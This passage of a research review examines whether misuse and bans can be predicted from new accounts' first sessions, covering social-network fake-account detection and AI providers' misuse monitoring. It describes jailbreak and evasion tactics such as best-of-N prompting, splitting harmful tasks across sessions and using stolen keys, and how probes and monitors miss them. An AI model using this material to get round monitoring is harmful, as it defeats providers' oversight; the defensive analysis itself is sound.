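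*Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) used only sign-up information to detect fake accounts on WeChat, China's largest social network. The study found that fake accounts tend to register in synchronised and abnormal ways. Its system, Ianus, measures how synchronised and unusual the registrations of each pair of accounts are, then links suspicious pairs in a network. A batch of accounts from one operator forms a dense cluster, while the account of someone who signs up alone has few links or none.

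WeChat put Ianus into daily use, and Ianus flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts. The company's security team checked flagged accounts by hand and found that over 96% were fake. This implies that at least 38% of all new registrations were fake, a very high base rate that makes high precision much easier to reach. Even so, up to 16,000 of every million new accounts could have been real users wrongly flagged.

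Ianus detects bulk registration, so its success isn't evidence about individuals. Someone who opens one account and later becomes abusive doesn't belong to a cluster. Early behaviour may not identify such a person either. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who also studied WeChat, classify over 90% of its malicious accounts as "growing-up accounts", which act like ordinary users for a while, making friends and commenting on posts, before they start a campaign.

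Friend requests do leave evidence, however. *Friend or Faux* describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system for detecting fake accounts that have passed the checks at registration but haven't yet made enough connections to do damage. It uses data on whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. According to Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020), as few as 20 requests can be enough to identify a fake. Strangers who ignore a request are judging the account, much as readers judge a comment by voting it down.

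*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) makes much greater use of connections. It describes a system, DEC, that looks for abusive accounts Facebook's other defences have missed. DEC relies on "deep features" that summarise whatever is linked to an account, such as the average age of its friends or the other accounts that registered from the same internet address. It ignores the account's own characteristics, such as its age or number of friends. The system looks as far as friends of friends and produces more than 20,000 features per account.

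Xu and colleagues ignored the account's own characteristics because abusers can easily change them and because such characteristics can dominate a classifier's decisions. When the researchers included link posting as an input to an experimental spam model, it flagged almost everyone who posted links.

With 20,000 features, a classifier needs an enormous number of labelled examples, and careful human labels are expensive. DEC gets around this in two stages:

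1. A neural network trains on cheap labels: about 32 million from simple rules, user reports and known attacks, and 260 million accounts that nobody had acted against. When reviewers checked a sample of the cheap labels, 90% to 95% were right. The network learns to predict four kinds of abuse at once (fake accounts, hijacked accounts, spam and scams), and in doing so boils the 20,000 features down to 32 numbers.
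2. A small set of decision trees trains on those 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had labelled, half of them abusive.

The researchers tested the system on 60,000 other accounts, again half abusive, all of which had already passed earlier checks.

| Model | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| The account's own behaviour only | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
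| Deep features, cheap labels only | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Deep features, both stages | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The careful labels raised the AUC by only 0.01 but more than doubled the number of abusive accounts that Facebook could catch at that precision. Comparing the models by AUC alone would have greatly understated the benefit of the second stage.

The 95% precision holds only for a test set that is half abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that without DEC about 5.2% of active accounts would have been abusive, and at that rate the same threshold would give a precision of only about 51%. Precision in use stayed above 97% for a month, so Facebook must have been acting only on much stronger evidence, which lowers recall. DEC removed roughly a quarter of the abusive accounts, reducing their share of active accounts from the estimated 5.2% to 3.8%. That is still substantial, because these accounts had already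 got past Facebook's other defenses.

DEC is harder to apply to newcomers, though. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it has less information to use when an account has few connections, and a new account usually has few. A shared device or internet address is available immediately, but the age of friends' friends is available only after the account has made friends.

### What recent studies add

*Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour, distinguishes two lines of work. One assesses the risk that a particular user poses, based on that user's past. The other tries to detect harm early, often from the first two or three comments in a thread. Predicting a newcomer's ban has to combine the two, because it assesses a particular user from similarly little evidence.

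Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, though they don't predict bans from first posts. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026) predicts which Reddit users will later join incel communities, groups of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and are often hostile to women. Users' activity and the threads they commented in both helped with prediction. Future members' commenting patterns were significantly more alike than those of other users. The study treats this as a sign of social influence. People with similar grievances could equally be drawn to the same threads, but which explanation is right matters little for prediction.

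*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compares Twitter users whom the platform suspended with users it did not. Annotators had labelled one tweet from each user. Even among users whose labelled tweet was neutral, the suspended accounts were much younger, with a median age of 112 days against 1,035. They typically had 21 followers, and 23.2% of their other tweets were scams, compared with 0.2% for accounts that weren't suspended. The labelled tweet therefore doesn't explain these suspensions. The comparison is retrospective, so it doesn't establish how early anyone could have predicted them.

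*Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that trends in activity, the number of comments and their timing are also among the best predictors of who leaves a platform after moderators intervene.

These results add evidence that behaviour and connections help predict new outcomes as well. They don't establish how well a modern language model could predict a future ban from a newcomer's first posts.

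### Which signals recur

The main tests differ so much in window, label and share of positives that their scores can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Platform and window | Label | Positives in the data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, VEWS | Wikipedia, from the first edit | Blocked for vandalism | 51% | Support vector machine | Accuracy 77.4% after one edit, 87.8% overall |
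| Kumar and colleagues, JODIE | Reddit, history up to each post | Last post before a ban | 0.05% | Recurrent neural network | AUC 0.599 |
| Kumar and colleagues, JODIE | Wikipedia, history up to each edit | Last edit before a ban | 0.14% | Recurrent neural network | AUC 0.831 |
| Blackburn and Kwak | *League of Legends*, up to five reported matches | Tribunal verdict | Not stated | Random forest | AUC 0.80 |
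| Yuan and colleagues | WeChat, registration only | Fake account | At least 38% (implied) | Network of account pairs | Precision over 96% |
| Xu and colleagues | Facebook, connections at time of check | Abusive account | 50% | Neural network and decision trees | AUC 0.90 |

Behaviour and network links were the most widely useful signals, working on every platform here except perhaps Reddit. The specific signal varies by platform, such as which page a Wikipedia editor opens first, how a player performs, or which accounts registered together. VEWS, Ianus and DEC show that these signals can work without anyone reading what the user wrote.

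Other people's reactions to a user are a strong signal where they exist. They were the best early signal on the news sites, and they helped in *League of Legends* and in Facebook's friend requests. Facebook (2020), describing another of its detection systems, also notes that other accounts react differently to fake accounts than to ordinary ones. On Wikipedia, however, reverts added little to what the editing pattern already showed. Reactions are also available only after the user has done something and somebody has seen it.

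Text ranks last among the early signals, mostly because the studies measured it crudely. The news-site study, JODIE and the Tribunal study all relied heavily on counting words from fixed lists, which can't distinguish a threat from a joke about one. Their results are evidence that word counts are a weak signal, but they don't show how well other ways of analyzing text would work.

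## What can an AI provider see when an account is new?

On the news sites, other people's reactions to a newcomer's posts were more informative than the posts themselves. An AI provider doesn't have those reactions, because nobody else is in the conversation to vote a message down or report it. But it has far more text to analyze, and a current language model can interpret it.

In their 2025 plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues list six inputs that could help a developer decide whether a user is attempting misuse:

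1. the user's prompt
2. the model's initial response, which the developer may hide from the user
3. the earlier part of the same conversation
4. the user's past interactions with AI models
5. other users' past interactions with AI models
6. background information about the user

The first two inputs are available from the first request, and the third from the second message. The fourth is empty for a new account and contains little even after a few sessions. A forecast about a newcomer therefore has to rely on the fifth, probably through a classifier fitted to older accounts, and on the sixth, which at first is only what the person revealed at sign-up. Shah and colleagues add that a developer may want to use only some of these inputs because of cost, privacy or the inconvenience of identity checks. They describe what developers could do, so the list isn't evidence of what Google checks when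 someone opens an account.

### What happens to the four forum signals

**Text** on an AI service includes prompts, outputs and tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other software, such as a command to run a program. A prompt has to be fairly explicit to work, so someone who wants a fake email from a bank must ask for one or something close to it. The provider can also see the model's reply. OpenAI says that its automated systems analyse "user content and behavior" with tools including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. These methods are much better than counting swear words, so the poor results for text on the news sites don't show how well it would predict bans on an AI service.

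On an AI service, **activity** means the volume, timing and repetition of requests. Providers already count requests to bill for them, as *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) pointed out when AI services mostly did jobs such as recognising faces. The paper suggested that a high rate of face-recognition requests could indicate surveillance of a whole population, but stressed that such patterns only indicate possible misuse.

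Repetition can be more revealing than volume. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. An ordinary user rarely has a reason to do that. Volume is especially hard to interpret for a new account. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for usage above the expected level, an idea they borrow from banking, but a newcomer has no usual level, and a business that connects its software to a model may send thousands of requests on the first day. They also suggest asking people who want access to risky capabilities for a statement of intended use and then checking whether their requests fit it, which would at least give the provider something to compare the first sessions with.

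**Moderators' deletions** correspond to classifier flags and refusals by the model. The closest match to the share of posts deleted, one of the news-site features, is the share of an account's requests that a classifier flags. OpenAI does something similar for business customers, sorting requests by risk and acting if an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels. A provider could also count refusals, although OpenAI doesn't mention doing so in its description of these checks. Flags arrive much faster than deletions did and can cover requests that no person will ever read. But a single flag is less reliable than a single deletion, because a moderator on CNN could see the whole thread and the other people in it.

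**Other users' votes, replies and reports** have almost no counterpart on AI services. ChatGPT has a thumbs-down button, but users press it to rate the model. Someone who receives a fraudulent email might complain, but only after the harm, and without knowing which account or even which AI service produced it. A business customer's staff may notice what a colleague is doing, which is probably the nearest thing to a reader's report. This is a big loss, because readers' reactions improved predictions so much on the news sites.

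### Evidence from outside the conversation

Sign-up data partly make up for this. On WeChat, they were enough to catch fake accounts that had not yet posted anything. An AI provider has similar data, plus some that the forum studies lacked.

OpenAI, for example, lists billing information among the data it holds on API customers. A natural use of this data would be to check whether a new account uses a banned customer's payment card, but OpenAI doesn't mention this check where it lists the data.

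Providers also record devices and locations. According to OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’*, logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions can set off an alert. OpenAI presents these alerts as protection for the account's owner and notes that they don't necessarily indicate wrongdoing. They would be of limited use against a newcomer, because a provider can't recognize an unexpected location until it knows where the person usually is. A network address can be informative straight away if it belongs to a sanctioned country, another signal that Shah and colleagues take from banking. They add that a developer may need to prohibit VPNs, which disguise a user's address, to trust this signal.

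Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from businesses. In such cases, the account may have a long, clean history even though the person using it is new. A system that applied extra scrutiny only to new accounts would miss that person.

Verified identity is mainly evidence in a user's favour. Shah and colleagues suggest requesting government identification from people who want access to risky capabilities, and checking their names against lists of known terrorists. OpenAI already lets security professionals verify their identity to get fuller access for cybersecurity work. A provider can infer very little from the absence of a verified name, because most users have never had a reason to provide one.

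Links between accounts may be the strongest evidence about someone who hasn't yet typed anything. OpenAI says that when it bans a user, it may ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It must have some way of linking accounts, which it doesn't describe, and organised abusers will try to hide those links.

Companies document some of these uses, while others are plausible guesses:

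| Signal | Form in an AI service | Available at the first request? | Use against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompts, outputs, tool calls | Yes | Documented |
| Activity | Volume, timing, repetition | Hardly | Documented for repeated risky requests |
| Moderators' actions | Classifier flags | For that request only | Documented |
| Moderators' actions | Refusals | For that request only | Inferred |
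| Other users' reactions | Almost none | No | – |
| Payment | Billing details | If the user pays | Inferred |
| Device and location | Login records | Yes, with no history to compare | Documented for account security, inferred for misuse |
| Identity | Verified name | If the user has applied | Documented for access to cybersecurity work |
| Links between accounts | Accounts with the same owner | Sometimes | Documented, but not the method |

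### How a detector turns a request into evidence

Classifier flags do much of the work in this table, so it helps to know how a provider might produce one. A recent example is the Iris Cyber Probe, the subject of *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at the AI company Reflection AI and built the probe for its language model, Beam. It works like this:

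1. Beam processes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token it computes a large set of numbers, called activations.
2. The probe, a small separate classifier, compresses these numbers and uses them to update a running summary of the conversation. Its judgement can therefore reflect earlier messages as well as the current one.
3. It gives the token a harm score from 0 to 1.
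4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alert, even if the model is in the middle of an answer.

The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. It takes much more computing than the probe, which reuses work that Beam has already done.

To test the probe, Alfano and colleagues divided long sessions with AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label the chunks as harmful or harmless. They set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign sessions in a validation set, which is data reserved for such adjustments. On fresh test sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign sessions, slightly above the limit. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model used as a text monitor and held to the same 5% limit, detected 72.7%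 of harmful chunks.

This is an impressive result for a detector that uses so little compute, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe was trained on more than a million chunks labelled by the same process as the test chunks, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to apply. The researchers also left out chunks that the labelling process couldn't clearly classify, which are presumably the borderline cases that cause the most trouble in practice. The 93.1% is a share of chunks and the 5.44% is a share of sessions, so they can't be combined to calculate precision.

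Another of their tests is closer to a new account's first request, which has no earlier conversation behind it. They gave the detectors 1,000 harmful and 750 benign cybersecurity requests, each on its own, with the thresholds unchanged. The probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the benign ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. All three text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates, which a provider with many innocent users needs. Shah and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of detectors, since they tend to fail on different cases. A probe that takes little compute could screen every request and pass the doubtful ones to a slower model or a person.

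An alert is only about a piece of text, so a provider has to combine many scores to get evidence about an account. It could take the highest score so far, or track what share of requests exceed the threshold and whether that share is rising. Alfano and colleagues tested sessions rather than accounts, so we can only infer how well this would work.

One tempting method is to treat any alert as a mark against the account, and it goes wrong quickly. If each benign session has a 5.44% chance of an alert, and the chances are independent, then the chance that an innocent user gets at least one in ten sessions is

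1 − (1 − 0.0544)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

Much of the benign material in that test was hard to tell from misuse. On 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged only 0.56%, which would give about a 5% chance of at least one false alert over ten sessions. Requiring several alerts would bring both numbers down, but by less than the formula suggests, because alerts on one account aren't independent. Someone who analyses computer viruses for a living will set off the detector repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

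### What triggers OpenAI's checks

OpenAI has published some details of how it uses suspicious requests to identify suspicious accounts, though its descriptions keep changing. In a June 2026 help article about its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI listed two triggers for additional safety checks: the content of the current request or response, and a high volume of recent requests about cybersecurity or biology that its automated systems classified as potentially risky.

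The second trigger led to an account-level check, a safeguard applied to an account's later requests because of its recent history. OpenAI said it might temporarily check every request from such an account to its two more capable GPT-5.6 models, including requests on unrelated subjects. Further risky activity could prolong the checks.

This history also carried over between products. According to the article, once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, recent activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could affect requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa, if the person used the same OpenAI account. Someone new to ChatGPT might therefore already have a record. A person new to both products would have none, so only the content of a request could trigger a check until they had sent many risky ones.

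By 31 July the article, now called *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentioned the triggers, the account-level checks or the connection between products. OpenAI may have changed only the description, but a change to the system is plausible because OpenAI had announced on an earlier page, *Cyber Safety*, that it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases.

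In *Path to Astra* (2026), a September post about safeguards for its Astra model, OpenAI said that the model would refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from "accounts assessed as higher risk", and that its monitoring would take in more context for these users. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI assesses risk, so outsiders can't tell whether a new account could count as higher risk because of its first sessions, or whether being new counts against it.

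The rules for API customers are somewhat clearer. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may temporarily limit access to its specialised cybersecurity models if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. It doesn't specify the thresholds, perhaps because abusers who knew them could stay just below them.

### One account, thousands of users

An API customer's account can combine requests from many people, a problem that forums don't have. If a tutoring company builds an app on an OpenAI model and 50,000 students use it, all their requests reach OpenAI through the company's account. If one student starts asking about nerve agents, OpenAI sees an odd request from a long-standing customer, among millions of ordinary ones.

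OpenAI's `safety_identifier` is a code that the customer attaches to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI recommends hashing the user's email address or internal ID (converting it into a scrambled string) so that the code contains no personal information. OpenAI says the code lets it trace activity to an individual, so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation. If requests lack identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation's access to the cybersecurity models, but with them it may instead limit one user's access after human review and warnings.

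The code lets OpenAI link one student's requests, but only the tutoring company knows how old the student's account is, how they pay and what device they use. Identifiers are optional, and they don't carry over between APIs or sessions unless the customer sends the same value each time. If the app generated a new code for every session, each student would look like a new user in every session. OpenAI also relies on the customer to stop a blocked person from opening another account in the app. The company that built the app can therefore judge these newcomers much better than OpenAI can.

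### What the provider loses if it keeps no data

The provider's agreement with the customer determines how much of the first session is still available during the second. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. A new account's first sessions will usually all fall within those 30 days, so the limit hardly matters for them.

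OpenAI doesn't keep some businesses' prompts or responses after processing a request, an arrangement called zero data retention. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the existing safeguards for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. They can stop an openly harmful request, but not an attack split into innocuous pieces, like the one in *Magnet*.

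OpenAI says that, even for customers with zero data retention, it may limit an end user or a whole organisation once suspicious cybersecurity activity reaches certain thresholds. It probably keeps some count of flags after discarding the text that caused them, since it could hardly apply a threshold otherwise. But without the text, nobody can check whether three flags came from an attack or from a security course.

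OpenAI has to approve this arrangement, so someone who signs up alone can't choose it. The gap mostly applies to people who use the model through an approved business, including anyone who has stolen the business's credentials.

Anthropic decided that the gap was too large for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, it required prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days on every platform, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Its consumer plans already kept conversations. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the requirement hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's promise to serve its most advanced models without keeping customers' data.

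The two companies have since arrived at similar solutions. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing leaves the text on the customer's infrastructure, or stores it on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep the records in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems there analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

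These designs restore the link between a user's first and second sessions without letting the provider's staff read either. But they make it harder for the provider to recognise a wrong flag. OpenAI can't examine the conversation behind an alert unless the customer shares it, so it will often have to depend on the customer to report mistakes.

Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. According to *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, in 2024 Microsoft analyzed prompts and outputs for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its rules. Some customers could apply to modify this monitoring, so how much Microsoft could learn about a new user depended partly on which customer's account the user came through.

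### The same request from a tester and an intruder

Even a provider that keeps a record of everything may be unable to tell from a first request whether a user intends harm. Suppose two people open accounts and both ask an AI agent to find out which machines on a company's network are reachable and what software each one runs. One works for a security firm the company hired to look for weaknesses, and the other intends to steal the company's data.

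An intruder and someone working with a company's permission can send the same text and carry out the same activity. A classifier that receives identical inputs will give both people the same score, so it will flag both or neither. Only one has the company's permission, which is recorded in a contract that the AI provider has never seen. The intruder can also claim to have permission, which takes a few seconds to type.

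Many cybersecurity requests are like this. OpenAI describes some cybersecurity capabilities as "dual-use", including penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), large-scale scanning and malware analysis. Alfano and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they prepared their data. They always treated writing security patches as harmless and stealing credentials as harmful, but counted penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only if the purpose was malicious. A detector can learn that rule and still be unable to determine the purpose from a single request.

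Later requests sometimes reveal a user's intent. In one of their synthetic sessions, a user claims to be retiring a billing system and asks the agent to inventory the machines it can reach. The probe raises no alert. The user then asks the agent to overwrite the financial ledger with random data so that nobody can recover it, and the probe raises an alert. Kimi K3 flags neither request. An administrator who really was retiring the system might ask for something similar, so even this alert is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of harmful intent.

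Evidence from outside the conversation can help sooner. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reviews security professionals and organisations and gives approved ones fuller access to its models. An intruder would have to fake or steal this approval, but a tester who hasn't applied yet still looks exactly like an intruder. Approval also doesn't give a tester permission to attack a particular network, so an approved tester could still scan one whose owner never agreed. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope of the job, which the developer may know but OpenAI usually won't.

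## Are the first AI sessions enough, or does misuse show only over time?

There seems to be no published study that predicts bans on an AI service from an account's first sessions. Providers may have run such tests privately, but apparently none has given researchers access to its records the way Disqus did for the news-site study.

The nearest published work comes from computer security. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) describe how the security company CrowdStrike detects people who abuse its own products, such as an intruder who logs in as a customer and switches off the alarms. They found "minimal academic literature" on the problem. They had too few confirmed cases to rely on an ordinary classifier, and some of those were exercises by CrowdStrike's own staff, so their system looks for unusual events and combines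 them with risk ratings from investigators. It raised coverage of known abuse by 35% and cut monthly alerts by 30% compared with the fixed rules it was meant to improve on. But it detects abuse in progress, sometimes by an intruder in a long-standing account, and doesn't forecast what newcomers will do.

For AI services, the evidence comes mostly from cases that companies chose to publish and from researchers' tests of detectors on artificial users. Some of the misuse in these cases was visible almost immediately, but some could not have been detected from the first sessions alone.

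### Misuse that is visible at once

Some people ask directly for what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute, which added to the company's concern. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

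Early detection can also mean detection early in a criminal project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a malware developer who used the company's models to speed up the work. This use allowed OpenAI to find the threat "in what looked like its early stages". The quote refers to the malware, and the account may have been in use for some time.

A user's reaction to a refusal is also informative. TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance* reports that the model refused direct requests for malicious code, and that the hackers then rephrased them or asked for general technical help. All this can happen within one session. Honest users will also rephrase a harmless question if the model refuses it, so the provider has to look at what the person keeps asking for, not just count retries.

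Automated sign-ups can look suspicious before anyone types a message. Anthropic found a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which operators affiliated with Alibaba used to harvest Claude's answers for training their own models. The payments company Stripe reports blocking more than 550,000 high-risk free trials at four AI businesses in two months. That figure comes from the vendor itself, and many people who open a second free trial just don't want to pay. Providers have also begun to ask for more information at sign-up. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for government identification and a live selfie.

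In one of Anthropic's cases, the sign-up evidence was much clearer than the conversation. Someone created an account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. Its logins came through intermediate servers that a banned account farm had also used. More than a dozen unrelated customers used Claude through the account, exchanging tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

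Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the drafting, because the research also had legitimate uses and focused on weakening the virus. Someone reading the conversation would have had trouble deciding whether it was misuse, but the account looked suspicious from the start. A detector that needed several weeks of history would have been no use, since the customer finished within an hour. However, the sign-up evidence only revealed a covert reseller and couldn't show which of the customers, if any, meant harm.

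### Misuse that only time reveals

Some owners deliberately make their accounts look ordinary at first. Stripe warns in *Real-time API abuse prevention for SaaS and AI platforms* that attackers create accounts in bulk and leave them idle until they have passed early fraud checks, or sell them once they have aged. A provider may therefore have no sessions to examine in such an account's first week.

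Theft is a harder problem. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed a sample of stolen data that criminals gave away in August 2026. Malware had collected the data from 5,871 computers. The sample contained 561 Anthropic session tokens, which keep a browser logged in, and 164 had not expired. It also contained 24 working API keys for four AI services. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. In another, a political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

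The first sessions of a stolen account come from its owner, so they can't reveal the thief. To detect the theft, the provider has to notice a later change in how the account is used.

CrowdStrike's system does this with devices. For each user *u* it estimates how normal a feature *x* is, such as the browser:

P(*x* | *u*) = (*N*(*x*, *u*) + α) / (*N*(*u*) + 1),

where *N*(*u*) is the number of past events for that user, *N*(*x*, *u*) is the number that had the feature, and α is the share of events that brought something new. Suppose someone has logged in 40 times, always with Chrome. Then α is 1/40, and a first login with Firefox scores about 0.0006, which is very unusual. After only one login, α is 1 and the same switch scores 0.5. The method is therefore almost useless for a newcomer.

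*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviour, using 100 *League of Legends* accounts. Its detector compares an account's recent matches with the 20 before them. The researchers had told players which habits to change, so real account thieves and buyers might be harder to spot. If misuse continues long enough, it becomes part of the baseline and the account looks normal again.

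Some harm isn't visible in any single conversation, early or late. Anthropic found a company that had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play invented people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. No single conversation showed that users were being deceived and charged, so an investigator had to look at how the whole business worked.

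OpenAI has started to carry some evidence from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In the company's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it's hard to know how often the model still failed. As of May 2026, the summaries covered only those two subjects, and OpenAI was considering them for biology and cybersecurity. They change how the model answers, which is different from predicting who will be banned.

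Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so they can't show what share of misuse is visible early. It seems clear that first sessions can be enough to detect blunt requests and mass sign-ups, but a forecast adds least there because a filter on requests or registrations can already catch many of them. A forecast would be more valuable for accounts with a slightly odd start, but no one has published an estimate of how many of those go on to cause harm.

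### Detectors that remember earlier sessions

If one session isn't enough, a provider can combine several. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Its benchmark needed questions that safety-trained models refuse, weak models get wrong, and strong models could answer if they didn't refuse. Of 4,800 candidate questions, only 50 on biology passed every filter, and the researchers added others on cybersecurity. Both this paper and *Magnet* found that some models give more help with a harmful task when no single request reveals the whole task.

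To test detection, Brown and colleagues had a model break down both questions that AI models refuse and questions they answer freely into smaller, innocent-looking ones. A detector then classified each smaller question by which kind it came from. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Training it on examples from the same source raised this to 0.76.

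The researchers next simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each. For each user, the system kept the prompts with the highest harm scores, up to 30, and a classifier judged them together. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was probably better at working out how the prompts fitted together, which suggests that storing more prompts has limited value unless the detector can also reason about them.

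Precision fell as harmful prompts became a smaller share of a user's history. This would be a serious problem on a real service, where someone planning a fraud may use the same account for homework and recipes. The AUC combines short and long histories, so it doesn't show how few prompts would have been enough. For a user with only ten prompts, the system keeps all ten.

The detector in *Magnet* ignores what users say they want. It keeps an inventory of what they have obtained, in four steps:

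1. Experts list the harms to watch for and the parts that each one requires.
2. For each session, a language model reads the AI's outputs, but not the user's messages, and marks every part on the list as 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not.
3. The system merges these lists for each user ID. Once a part has appeared, it stays in the inventory, and repeats add nothing.
4. An alarm sounds when the inventory contains a large enough share of the parts of any one harm.

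Suppose the experts decide that a phishing campaign needs a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions, and the alarm goes off at two of the three.

| Session | What the user obtained | Form | Email | Hosting |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | A login page | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A pasta recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The login page in new colours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A password-reset email | 0 | 1 | 0 |
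| Inventory | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The alarm sounds after the fourth session. No session looked bad, and a detector that judged each one separately would probably have stayed silent.

But a baker who wants customers to log in and order cakes also needs a login page, a password-reset email and somewhere to host the site, so the baker's inventory would be identical. Ignoring stated intentions makes the system harder to fool with a cover story, but it also means that a true explanation can't clear anyone. The paper suggests adding intent afterwards as a separate signal, which a provider would surely have to do before acting on such an alarm.

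Because nothing ever leaves the inventory, false alarms should also become more likely as an account ages. Suppose each session of an innocent user has a 2% chance of producing any given part, independently of the others. The chance of having collected all three parts after *n* sessions is

(1 − 0.98ⁿ)³,

which is about 0.1% after five sessions and 65% after a hundred. Real sessions aren't independent and 2% is a made-up figure, but the direction is right unless old entries expire. The same formula shows why this approach suits newcomers badly. In five sessions, a patient attacker may not have collected much either.

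The researchers tested three detectors, all using the same language model, on 336 scenarios. The harmful scenarios came from simulated attacks involving phishing and incendiary devices. The harmless ones seem to have been a mix of real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks that failed. One detector judged each session separately. Another kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, much as Brown and colleagues' system does, and judged them together. The table includes F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

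| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Inventory | about 95% (implied) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Combining sessions clearly helped, since judging each one separately missed more than half of the attacks. The advantage of the inventory over the 20 messages is much less certain. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, the inventory caught about 126 and the 20 messages about 121, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting failed attacks as harmless is also a problem for ban prediction, because a provider would want to know about someone who tried to build a phishing site even if they obtained nothing.

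The test also assumed that an attacker uses one user ID and doesn't adapt to the detector, whereas organised abusers often use several accounts. The inventory covers only harms that an expert has already broken down into parts, so the detector would miss a new kind of attack.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, try to avoid depending on such a list. They trained a small model to search past queries for any with the same hidden aim as the current one, even if the wording and topic differ. A safety classifier then judges the queries together. Their model found related queries better than much larger general-purpose search models did. But the model still needs earlier queries to search, and a new account has hardly any.

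### How to test early prediction fairly

An AI provider could answer much of this question from its own records, but it would need to avoid several mistakes that make forecasts look more accurate than they are.

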